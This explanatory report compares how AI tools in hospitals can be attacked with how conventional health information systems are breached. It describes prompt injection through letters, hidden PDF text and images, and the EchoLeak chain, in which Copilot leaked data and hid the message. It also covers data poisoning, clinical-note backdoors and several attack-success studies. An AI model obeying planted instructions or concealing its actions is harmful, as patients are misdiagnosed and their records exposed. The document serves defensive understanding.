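# How AI systems in health care are exposed to attack, compared with conventional health information systems

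## What does adding AI to a health information system change?

A health information system is software that hospitals, clinics, pharmacies and insurers use to store and exchange patient information. A large hospital runs several. Its record system holds each patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and letters. Its image archive stores X-rays, CT scans and other images, each labelled with the patient and examination it belongs to, and sends them to radiologists' screens. Its billing system turns the care a patient received into coded claims, sends them to an insurer and tracks the payments.

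Conventional health information systems follow rules that programmers wrote and other people can look up. Some of these rules are elaborate, such as one that triggers a warning when two drugs on a patient's list interact. The software stores, moves and displays what people put into it, while staff work out what a letter implies or what a shadow on a scan might be.

Hospitals are now connecting AI systems to this software. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh (2024), in *Generative AI in Medical Practice*, describe tools that draft radiology findings from images, talk with patients about their symptoms and suggest treatments to physicians. These tools draw on existing records and archives. They also enlarge the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can put something into a system, change it or get something out.

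### The usual attacks on conventional systems

Security work on health data has three aims, each defined in the security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. According to the *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* from the US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, confidentiality means that no unauthorised person or computer process gets the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority. Availability means that an authorised person can reach and use the data on demand. A leaked diagnosis is a failure of confidentiality, a tampered blood group is a failure of integrity, and a record that will not open in an emergency is a failure of availability.

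*Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* (Nabi, Staynings and colleagues, 2025) criticizes regulators in most countries for looking almost only at confidentiality. Failures of availability can hurt patients more directly. The paper attributes one death and 14 injuries to the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, which took down pathology services for two London hospital trusts.

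Most attackers get in by ordinary means. Hacking accounted for 81% of reported large breaches of health information in 2024, and HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for that year lists compromised login details as one of the main routes. The software treats an intruder with a valid password as an employee. Investigators found default passwords still in use, weak passwords on administrator accounts, and remote access that required only a password. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code on a phone, blocks many of these logins, but organisations often introduced it only after a breach. In one case that HHS closed in 2024, attackers tried usernames and passwords from other websites on customer accounts at the eyewear retailer Warby Parker. The breach affected 197,986 people.

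Phishing gets the same result with a message that tricks its recipient into giving away a password or granting access. At Solara Medical Supplies, a Californian supplier to people with diabetes, a phishing attack gave attackers access to eight employees' email accounts and exposed the data of 114,007 people. At Children's Hospital Colorado, staff gave unknown outsiders permission to access their email accounts.

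Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files, and the attackers then demand money for the key. Attackers encrypted servers at Providence Medical Institute, a Californian physicians' organisation, three times in February and March 2018. Data can also be exposed without a break-in. Health Fitness, which runs wellness plans, misconfigured its own servers and exposed the health data of about 4,304 people.

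The remaining standard weakness is unpatched software. When a vendor discovers a flaw, it issues a patch to correct it, but anyone who knows of the flaw can exploit it until the customer installs the patch. Health care is slow to install patches for practical reasons. Nabi and colleagues point out that monitoring equipment in patients' homes usually connects to the hospital through a cheap consumer router with outdated software, and that newer American security requirements for medical devices do not apply to the millions of older devices in use.

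Getting into a network is often the hardest part of an attack. HHS investigators found networks where, after the initial login, few if any controls kept an intruder from reaching the systems that held patient data.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

The largest known breach of American health data, at Change Healthcare, followed this pattern closely. The company, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, is a clearinghouse that carries insurance coverage checks, claims and payments between health care providers and payers. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024).

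UnitedHealth's chief executive explained the cause to the US Senate that May (Witty, 2024). On February 12, 2024, criminals had used compromised credentials to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops and had no multi-factor authentication. The intruders moved from system to system, copied data out, and released ransomware nine days later. The company did not yet know how they had got in, so it cut the connections to Change's data centres, which kept the infection from spreading but also took many services offline. Southwick (2024), reporting on the hearing, put the ransom at $22 million.

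The official count of people affected took well over a year to settle. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* records a first filing, in July 2024, of 500 people, a placeholder equal to the minimum that puts a breach on the department's public list. The company's estimate rose to about 190 million in January 2025 and to about 192.7 million on July 31, 2025. The HHS report to Congress gives about 192 million for the year's largest breach, at an unnamed clearinghouse. Some double counting probably remains, since the trade publisher TechTarget reported that Change could not remove every duplicate because the spelling of names varied.

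In early March 2024, nearly 1,000 hospitals answered a survey by the American Hospital Association; 74% reported a direct effect on patient care and 94% a financial effect. Nearly 40% said that patients had trouble getting care because insurers' approvals were late. These percentages may be higher than the national figures, because the association represents hospitals and the worst-hit hospitals may have been the most likely to reply. By March 7, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again, but Change's payment processing had returned to only about 86% of its earlier level when Witty testified on May 1.

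Of the three aims, the attackers broke confidentiality by copying data and availability by locking it. The official accounts do not describe anyone altering claims or diagnoses to mislead. The attackers needed only a working password, because there was no second check at login, and the attack did not depend on any learned model.

### How an AI system handles data

The learned part of an AI system is its model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set these values by training. They run the model on examples, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled, compare its output with the correct answers, adjust the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times, without anyone writing a rule for what pneumonia looks like. In the next stage, called inference, the hospital applies the trained model to new patients, normally with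 the values fixed.

A large language model (LLM) goes through the same process with text. In training, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Developers usually train it further on example answers written by people and on people's judgements of which answers are better. At inference, it produces an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next.

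A model's context is everything it has to work from for one answer. In a hospital tool, this may include the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's question, parts of the patient's record and other documents. The model receives all of it as a single run of text, without separate channels for instructions and data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks on AI (NIST AI 100-2), traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to this lack of separation.

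Retrieval and tool use make LLMs more useful and also connect them to more data and software. With retrieval, software searches a collection, such as old letters or clinical guidelines, and adds the passages most relevant to a question to the model's context. The model can then use material that was not in its training data. An LLM that can use tools and choose its own steps is called an agent. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example for a patient's last potassium result. Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished. Besides running searches, the tools may send email or order tests.

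### A referral letter in two systems

Suppose a small outside clinic refers a 71-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat to a hospital's cardiology department. The referral letter arrives as a two-page PDF with his history, current medicines and a question about treatment.

A conventional document store accepts and saves the file, and a clerk or a matching rule attaches it to the right patient number. When the cardiologist opens it, the same two pages appear. The store works with the letter's labels: patient, date, sender and document type. It handles the letter the same way whether the dose is given as 5 mg or 50 mg.

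The letter can still do harm. A malicious PDF can exploit an unpatched flaw in the program that opens it. A forged letter can mislead the cardiologist, though they may notice that the dose looks odd and phone the clinic. Someone with a stolen password can read, delete or replace the letter. Of these attacks, only the forgery works through the letter's meaning, and it has to deceive a human reader.

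Now the hospital adds an AI assistant. It extracts the text of the PDF and places it in the LLM's context with the hospital's medicines list, the latest blood results and two older letters found by retrieval. The LLM then writes the cardiologist a half-page summary of why the man is coming, what he takes, and where the letter and the hospital record disagree. This is useful, and the store could not have done it. But the wording of the letter now affects what the software produces, so an outsider who can get a letter into the hospital's inbox can influence the summary without a password or a flaw in the PDF viewer. One way to do this is prompt injection, where text in a document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

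The table shows how the letter moves through both systems. Its last column lists only the opportunities for attack that the assistant adds to those the store already had.

| Step | What the conventional document store does | What the AI assistant does | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Accepts the PDF, attaches it to a patient number and saves it | Puts the letter's text into a context with the record and retrieved documents; its model has already learned from training data | Influence over the system through content alone, by sending a document or by planting material where the model learns or looks things up |
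| Processing | Applies written rules to labels such as patient, date and document type | Interprets letter and record together, using learned values | Wrong conclusions from software that is running as built; a chance to draw out data from the context or from training |
| Generation | Displays the stored letter to authorised staff | Writes a new summary; as an agent, it can also send requests to other software | False or leaked content in a document that staff take for the hospital's own; actions carried out with the assistant's permissions |

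How much of the last column applies depends on the tool. A model that receives one X-ray and returns a single probability gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than an assistant that searches the whole record and can send messages.

The conventional weaknesses all remain, because the assistant works on top of the existing document store. Anyone with a password to the store can still open it, and ransomware on the hospital's servers can now stop the assistant as well as the store. The assistant also brings conventional weaknesses of its own, because it runs on servers that somebody has to configure and patch, needs an account with permission to read records, and is often operated by an outside company. Vassilev and colleagues write that AI is software and inherits many of the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, such as reliance on other companies' components, and that it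 adds new dependencies, including training data and models from third parties. For LLMs, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, so a hospital may be trusting several suppliers whose work it cannot inspect.

Nabi and colleagues describe Change Healthcare as a single point of failure for thousands of providers, and they worry that market pressure could quickly put one vendor of AI-based patient monitoring in the same position. An attack on such a vendor could begin with a compromised password, as the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare did.

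The additional weaknesses are also harder to fix. The maker of a flawed PDF viewer can find the faulty code and issue a patch. A model that draws a wrong conclusion from an input crafted to mislead it has no faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from all its learned values together. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no mathematical proof of security. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

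### The three steps beside two published classifications

Intake, processing and generation are the steps data passes through in a system. Researchers usually classify attacks on AI by the attacker or by the stage of the model's life cycle, so their categories overlap with these steps but don't match them one to one.

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, which returns a label or a number (such as an X-ray classifier), from generative AI, which produces content (such as the letter assistant). Within each type, it sorts attacks by when they happen (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has full details of the model, to "black-box", where the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, like a patient using a clinic's chatbot.

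Attacks on intake can occur in both of NIST's stages, training and deployment. Someone who controls part of the training data can poison it before the hospital starts using the tool. The sender of the referral letter acts during deployment, using what the taxonomy calls resource control, the ability to change documents that the model will take in while running. Some attacks require action in both stages. A backdoor in a predictive model, for example, generally requires manipulated training data and, later, an input that contains the trigger. Attacks on processing rely on query access, which lets an attacker submit questions to the model and collect its answers, or on control over the model's parameters. The taxonomy does not treat generation as a separate stage, but includes it among the practices that make deployed applications vulnerable, especially where software turns a model's output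 into a command and runs it without human review, and where an agent feeds its results back into its own context.

NIST's list of goals starts from the three familiar aims, but it uses "integrity" differently from the HIPAA rule. Under HIPAA, integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed data without authority. In the NIST taxonomy, an integrity violation is an attack that makes the AI system perform wrongly, in the way the attacker wants. In the referral letter example, every document in the store may be exactly as its author left it, and the summary may still give the wrong dose because of what an outsider wrote. A hospital that checks only for unauthorised changes to its files would not detect this.

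The taxonomy also uses the term "privacy" instead of conventional security's "confidentiality", and extends it to leaks from a model's training data and theft of details about the model itself. For generative AI, it adds another goal, misuse, in which users get around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

Chen and Esmaeilzadeh divide the life of a generative AI system in health care into three phases: data collection and processing, model training and building, and implementation. They condensed these from earlier frameworks, one of which had five phases. By "processing" they mean preparing data for a model, so most of the first phase belongs under intake. Threats in that phase include tampered scans, spoofed readings from medical sensors and deliberately mislabelled genetic sequences. During model training and building, the model learns bad behaviour from bad examples. The referral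 letter enters only at implementation, where it passes through all three steps of the table within seconds.

Chen and Esmaeilzadeh's list is also wider than NIST's because it includes accidents as well as attacks. Among the accidents are mislabelled images, biased samples, and "hallucination", in which a model produces false statements that look authentic. The NIST list, by Vassilev and colleagues, leaves out failures that have no attacker behind them. In practice, a cardiologist who finds a wrong dose in a summary cannot tell from the summary alone whether somebody planted it or the model got it wrong. Chen and Esmaeilzadeh caution that many of the threats they list are common to AI in general. They argue that generative systems amplify these threats because such systems take in large volumes of varied data and because their output can flow back into the databases that other systems rely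 on.

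## How can text in a patient's record give an AI system orders?

The outside clinic's referral letter affects the assistant's summary because the LLM reads it together with the hospital's own instructions. Outside text acting as a command is an old problem in computing. Programmers can reliably prevent it in ordinary databases, but there is no equivalent solution for LLMs.

### How a database keeps data from becoming commands

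Most record systems keep their data in a database and query it in SQL, a language for commands such as "find every patient whose surname is Miller". Suppose a receptionist looks up patients by typing a surname into a box on a web page. A badly written program builds the command by pasting the typed text between two quotation marks, then sends it to the database. This works for "Miller", but in an attack called SQL injection, someone types a quotation mark followed by more SQL. The database treats that quotation mark as the end of the surname and the rest as part of the command. If the added SQL is a condition that holds for every patient, the database returns the whole patient list.

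A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the surname, which the database compares with the surnames it holds. If the attacker types the same text as before, the database searches for a patient with that text as a surname and finds nobody. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the database never treats the supplied value as a command.

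The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery. It is now rare in websites because years of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. David C wrote the article because many experienced web developers assume that prompt injection will be fixed in a similar way.

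### Why a language model has no placeholder

The hospital might give the letter assistant a standing instruction to summarise each referral for a cardiologist and list any conflicts with the record. The model receives that instruction in the same sequence of tokens as the letter and the rest of the context. For the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'"; unlike the database, it does not fix the command before the data arrive.

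A typical application labels where the standing instructions end and the documents begin, and the model's maker trains the model to give the instructions priority. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the documents, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, which other text in the context can outweigh.

Clinical documents make the problem worse because they are full of legitimate instructions. A genuine referral letter may include requests for the hospital to stop one drug, repeat a potassium test and write back within two weeks. The assistant should report these requests to the cardiologist without acting on them. A filter that deleted every sentence resembling an instruction would delete much of what the cardiologist needs to know.

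David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In the hospital, the deputy is the assistant, which is allowed to read the man's whole record, while the clinic that sent the letter is not. If a sentence in the letter makes the assistant copy an old psychiatric note into its reply, the clinic gets the note without logging in.

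Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, for example by making it check who is behind each request. An LLM cannot do this reliably, because it receives both the request and any statement about where it came from as text. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable", and thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection and can only make it less likely or less harmful.

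This argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, but not how often a particular model will follow one. Hospital staff can be tricked too, as the phishing cases at Solara and Children's Hospital Colorado showed, and hospitals still give them access to records. A hospital might reasonably accept the risk if a model followed planted instructions rarely enough, so the measured rates are important.

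### Who can write into a record

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured assistant to disregard its instructions and list every patient with HIV. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the system will later read, without using the system directly. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it.

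Indirect injection matters more for patient records because many people without a hospital password can add to them. Other clinics send letters, laboratories send reports, and patients fill in forms and send messages. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports that external radiologists deliver images on an unprotected CD or through a server whose protection varies. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) notes that progress notes often contain passages copied from earlier notes and other systems, so a sentence planted by an outsider could end up in a note that a hospital doctor has signed.

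The planted text can be invisible to staff. A PDF can contain white letters on a white background, type too small to notice, or zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page. Software that extracts text from the file usually collects these hidden characters too, so the LLM can receive text that the cardiologist doesn't see. Text can also be hidden in metadata, the descriptive fields attached to a file, such as its title or author. This only matters if the hospital's software passes those fields to the model, which the hospital can check with the vendor.

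A hidden instruction is hard for an attacker to explain away if somebody finds it. A visible sentence that reads like ordinary clinical advice is much easier to pass off as innocent, and in some experiments it has also been harder to stop.

### Medical advice and cancer images

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether injected text could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. The Korean team wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a patient and a chatbot. Their software added text to the patient's request for treatment before it reached the model. In the milder scenarios, such as one where the aim was to have red ginseng recommended to someone with diabetes, the added text built on the patient's own situation. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented meta-analyses and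 guidelines. One of these aimed to get the chatbot to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

The team ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the added text, for a total of 216 conversations. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with the added text (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without it. With the added text, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made the unsafe recommendation every time. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 runs, but refused all three times to recommend thalidomide. In 75 of the 108 conversations with the added text, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

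Small models are usually easier to mislead, so in October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models with a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None recommended it without the injection. Five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the attack was possible on the best models of the time.

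These results are hard to apply to hospital records because the text arrived inside the patient's own message, as if a malicious browser extension had rewritten it on the way out. An attacker with that much control over a patient's browser could probably rewrite the chatbot's answer too, without having to mislead the model. The study tells us more about how models respond to fabricated medical evidence than about how an attacker would deliver it. One of its headline figures also needs care, because Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 runs for the most harmful scenarios but place five scenarios in that class, which would make 45 runs.

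Clusmann and colleagues studied a more plausible way for an attacker's instructions to enter a hospital, as text inside a medical image. They collected 18 images of confirmed cancers (liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides) and asked four general-purpose models that accept both images and text to describe them. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to describe the organ but call it healthy. They put the instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself, or in another image that the model received just before.

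All four models missed far more cancers under attack. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without the instruction and 89% with it. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Tiny or very faint letters worked about as well as large, clear ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint letters were much less effective on the two Claude models.

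The team also tried two defences. One added a request for ethical behaviour to the prompt, and the other had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. For three of the models, neither defence helped, even when the two were combined. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical prompt cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%.

The study used only eighteen single images, and because all of them showed cancer, it could not measure false alarms. Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious tumours, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on them. The study still shows that text in an image can act as an instruction even when a radiologist would not notice it.

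### When several models discuss a case

One possible safeguard is to have several LLMs discuss a case, as doctors do in a case conference, so that one model can catch another's mistake. Sakib and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on two published research systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, using 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They added a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer to the end of each patient description. Two of their eight attacks used instructions to the model, and the other six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study or imitating an alert from the hospital's decision-support software.

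In one case, MDAgents correctly recommended the antiviral drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the researchers added a note saying that specialists favoured reassurance, MDAgents recommended that instead.

Having several AI agents discuss a case did not reliably help. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single LLM, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%). Every agent in the discussion reads the same record, so the planted passage can move most of them to the same wrong answer.

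The researchers then compared defences. The table gives the main results for MDAgents. Attack success is the share of cases in which the system answered correctly without an attack but gave the attacker's answer when attacked.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success (Qwen) | Attack success (Llama) | Accuracy without an attack (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
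| Warning | Tells the model that the data may try to change its instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% | 90.5% / 78.8% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the data begin and end | 27.8% | 62.0% | 90.5% / 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | A detector scores the text; a flagged record gets no answer | 18.7% | 36.3% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | An LLM looks for injected text, which software then removes | 15.0% | 23.9% | 90.7% / 80.4% |
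| Meta-SecAlign | A version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in data | Not tested | 54.7% | Not tested / 61.9% |
| The researchers' defence | Checks clinical judgements against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 89.0% / 81.2% |

The results for individual attacks show why the existing defences did so poorly. PromptGuard 2 always stopped the two attacks that gave an instruction, but made no difference to the six that used persuasion. Against whichever existing defence worked best, a note reporting that a specialist team agreed on the wrong answer succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Such a note contains no order to detect and looks like something a consultant might have written, and it might well fool a junior doctor too.

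The researchers' own defence separates findings (symptoms, examination results, test results) from judgements (diagnoses, recommendations, instructions), a distinction that doctors already make in their notes. It doesn't search for injections. One model labels each sentence as a finding or a judgement. If a judgement seems to support the system's answer, another model checks the judgements against the findings alone. Software removes any that fail, and the system answers again. This works because the models were better at checking the planted text than at resisting it. When the researchers asked a model to judge the passage separately, it rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases where the system had followed it.

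The defence hardly changed accuracy on unattacked cases, but it also discarded true notes that the checker could not confirm. Real records contain helpful notes of this kind, such as a specialist's diagnosis. When the researchers added a true note to each case, MDAgents' accuracy with Qwen rose from 89% to 98% without the defence, but only to 93% with it. On a set of much harder questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The checker tends to discard a specialist's opinion when the model knows too little to do without it, and in a hospital those are probably the cases in which someone consulted a specialist.

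The defence was also weaker against a persistent attacker. When an attacking LLM could see each answer and rewrite its passage up to five times, it succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The defence cannot protect against a false finding, such as an altered potassium result, because it treats the findings as true. (The next section covers false facts in the documents that a model looks up.) The records came from exam questions and benchmarks, which are much shorter and tidier than a real patient's file.

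### EchoLeak, a case from outside medicine

The experiments described so far changed a model's conclusions. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an outsider to take data. Thousands of businesses were using Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak* from the findings of Aim Labs, the security researchers who discovered it.

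The attacker first emailed an employee. The email read like an ordinary business request to its recipient, and it got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Later, when the employee asked Copilot a question about work, retrieval added the email to the model's context along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the context into the web address of an image in its answer.

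The attacker needed three more weaknesses to get the data out. Copilot removed ordinary web links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The employee's software loaded images automatically, so it requested the image's address and sent the data along with the request, without a click. A rule blocked images from unknown websites, but the attacker got around it by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. In the email, the attacker also told Copilot not to mention the message, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

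Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration on a real product, and the "real-world exploit" in the paper's title does not refer to an actual theft.

Most of the chain consisted of ordinary software flaws, which Microsoft could repair. No complete repair exists for the first step, in which a model followed instructions in a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside messages from internal documents in the model's context, and accept that an assistant may then miss relevant information. The hospital's letter assistant can't do without outside messages, as an office assistant often can, because its job is to read letters from outside.

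In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025), a British GP, describes agents that could process a general practice's incoming clinical letters, arrange tests and book appointments on their own. Armitage warns that a successful attack on one of these agents could expose the practice's entire patient database.

### What the defences achieve on newer models

David C groups the attempts to stop prompt injection into detecting attacks, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking which text is data. In David C's view, all three try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Marking can help somewhat. It made injection harder in Microsoft research that David C cites, but marking text with delimiters did not help MDAgents. Filters that look for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

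Training has achieved much more than this pessimism might suggest. The best picture of how well models resisted attack before the latest gains comes from a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, including some from health care, for a share of $40,000. To win, an attacker had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any trace of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. A medical AI assistant that dropped an urgent result from its summary would fail in the same way.

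The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers usually can't read the conversation so far or know exactly which action to trigger, but the participants could do both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

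Models released in September 2026 do considerably better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injection, up from 96.23% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of what it was. OpenAI has dropped some of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. It trained the new model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that also supplied the attacks for this test, so the result may overstate how well the model resists other attacks.

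Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark built from attacks in public contests like the one above. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with up to 15. Among other developers' models, the best had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 had no special protection against injection in this test, but in many of its products Anthropic adds detectors that inspect incoming content before the model acts on it.

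A hospital's choice of model therefore makes a very large difference, and the type of task matters too. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through its screen, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts. No attacks succeeded in tasks where it used tools as the letter assistant does.

### Why a low rate is not a boundary

A parameterised query works against every possible entry, whereas a rate of 0.1% is an average over a particular set of attacks. Gray Swan, the security company behind the benchmark, chose attacks that had worked on several models, and Anthropic reported results only for models that the contestants had not targeted. According to Anthropic, models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. A determined attacker would write new attacks for the model that the hospital uses.

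Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.1% per attempt, that is about 1.5% for 15 attempts and 63% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails in one version will often fail in the next. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On screen-based tasks, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the tenth. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

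The contest results also showed successes against each model rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no levelling off, so there was little sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Training agents on more injection attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that it had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

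None of these percentages is the chance that a hospital will suffer a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which measure the share of attack attempts that succeed in a test. Nearly all referral letters are harmless, and a 0.1% success rate applies only to the malicious ones. The sender of a malicious letter also has a harder task than a contestant, because they normally don't see the assistant's summary and can't tell whether their wording worked. However, they can practise on the same model if it is on public sale, and they can send one successful letter to many hospitals that use the same product.

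The low rates for newer models also leave a gap in the medical evidence. The benchmark Anthropic used counts harmful actions, such as leaking or deleting data, so it would not register a false specialist's note that changes a recommendation. Existing defences handled this kind of attack worst in the study by Sakib and colleagues, which tested only open models. Such a note may be the more likely attack on the letter assistant, since it requires no tools and no knowledge of the hospital's software.

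David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do if misled. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C writes, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

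## How can false data corrupt what a medical AI learns or looks up?

If someone changes a patient's blood group from O to A in a conventional record system, the false entry could kill that patient, but no other record changes. When a laboratory test contradicts the entry, staff can correct it, and the next doctor who opens the record sees the right blood group.

A false record in a model's training data can harm patients other than the one it describes. Suppose a hospital is training a model to flag urgent chest X-rays, and someone has labelled a few hundred images of collapsed lungs as normal. During training, each of those images shifts the model's parameters slightly towards the wrong answer. The model may then miss a collapsed lung in later patients whose X-rays look similar, even though nobody has tampered with their records. Deleting the mislabelled images afterwards does not repair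 the model, because their effect on its parameters is mixed with that of every other image. The dependable remedy is to remove the images and train the model again, which requires knowing which images were mislabelled.

False material can also reach a model through a document it retrieves. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data, but staff can fix the problem more easily than they can fix false training data, by deleting the document. The term "data poisoning" covers both false training data and false retrieved documents.

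### How ordinary poisoning and backdoors work

In ordinary poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give everyone wrong answers about a subject. They write false examples, such as articles claiming that a useful drug doesn't work, and put them where a developer collects training data. The model learns to predict the false text along with the true, and with enough false examples it repeats the false claim more often. A developer who tests the model on that subject has a reasonable chance of noticing the errors.

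A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker picks a trigger, such as an odd string of letters in a note or a small mark in the corner of an image. They add the trigger to some training examples and change the answers on those examples to the one they want. The model learns its normal task from the remaining clean examples, but it also learns that the trigger predicts the attacker's answer, because the two always occur together. It then works normally until it receives an input that contains the trigger. A hospital's tests before purchase will almost certainly not include the trigger, so the model will pass.

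In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) built a backdoor of this kind into language models that classify clinical notes. Lyu inserted short, meaningless strings of letters into real notes as triggers, changed the notes' labels, and trained the models on a mixture of altered and clean notes. The models then assigned notes containing the trigger to the class Lyu had chosen and classified other notes correctly. Lyu also changed the training procedure to make the models give the trigger more weight, which a supplier who trains models for hospitals could do but a clerk who can only add notes could not.

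### False medical articles in web text

LLM developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a small amount of medical misinformation by simulating an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text used to train LLMs.

In the study's supplement, the team sorted the Pile's many sources by how easily an outsider could plant false data in them. Most of the medical content comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, which the team counted as safe. However, a significant share comes from web pages that nobody reviews. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, an attacker could hide false articles in a page's code, where human visitors wouldn't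 see them but a program collecting text would.

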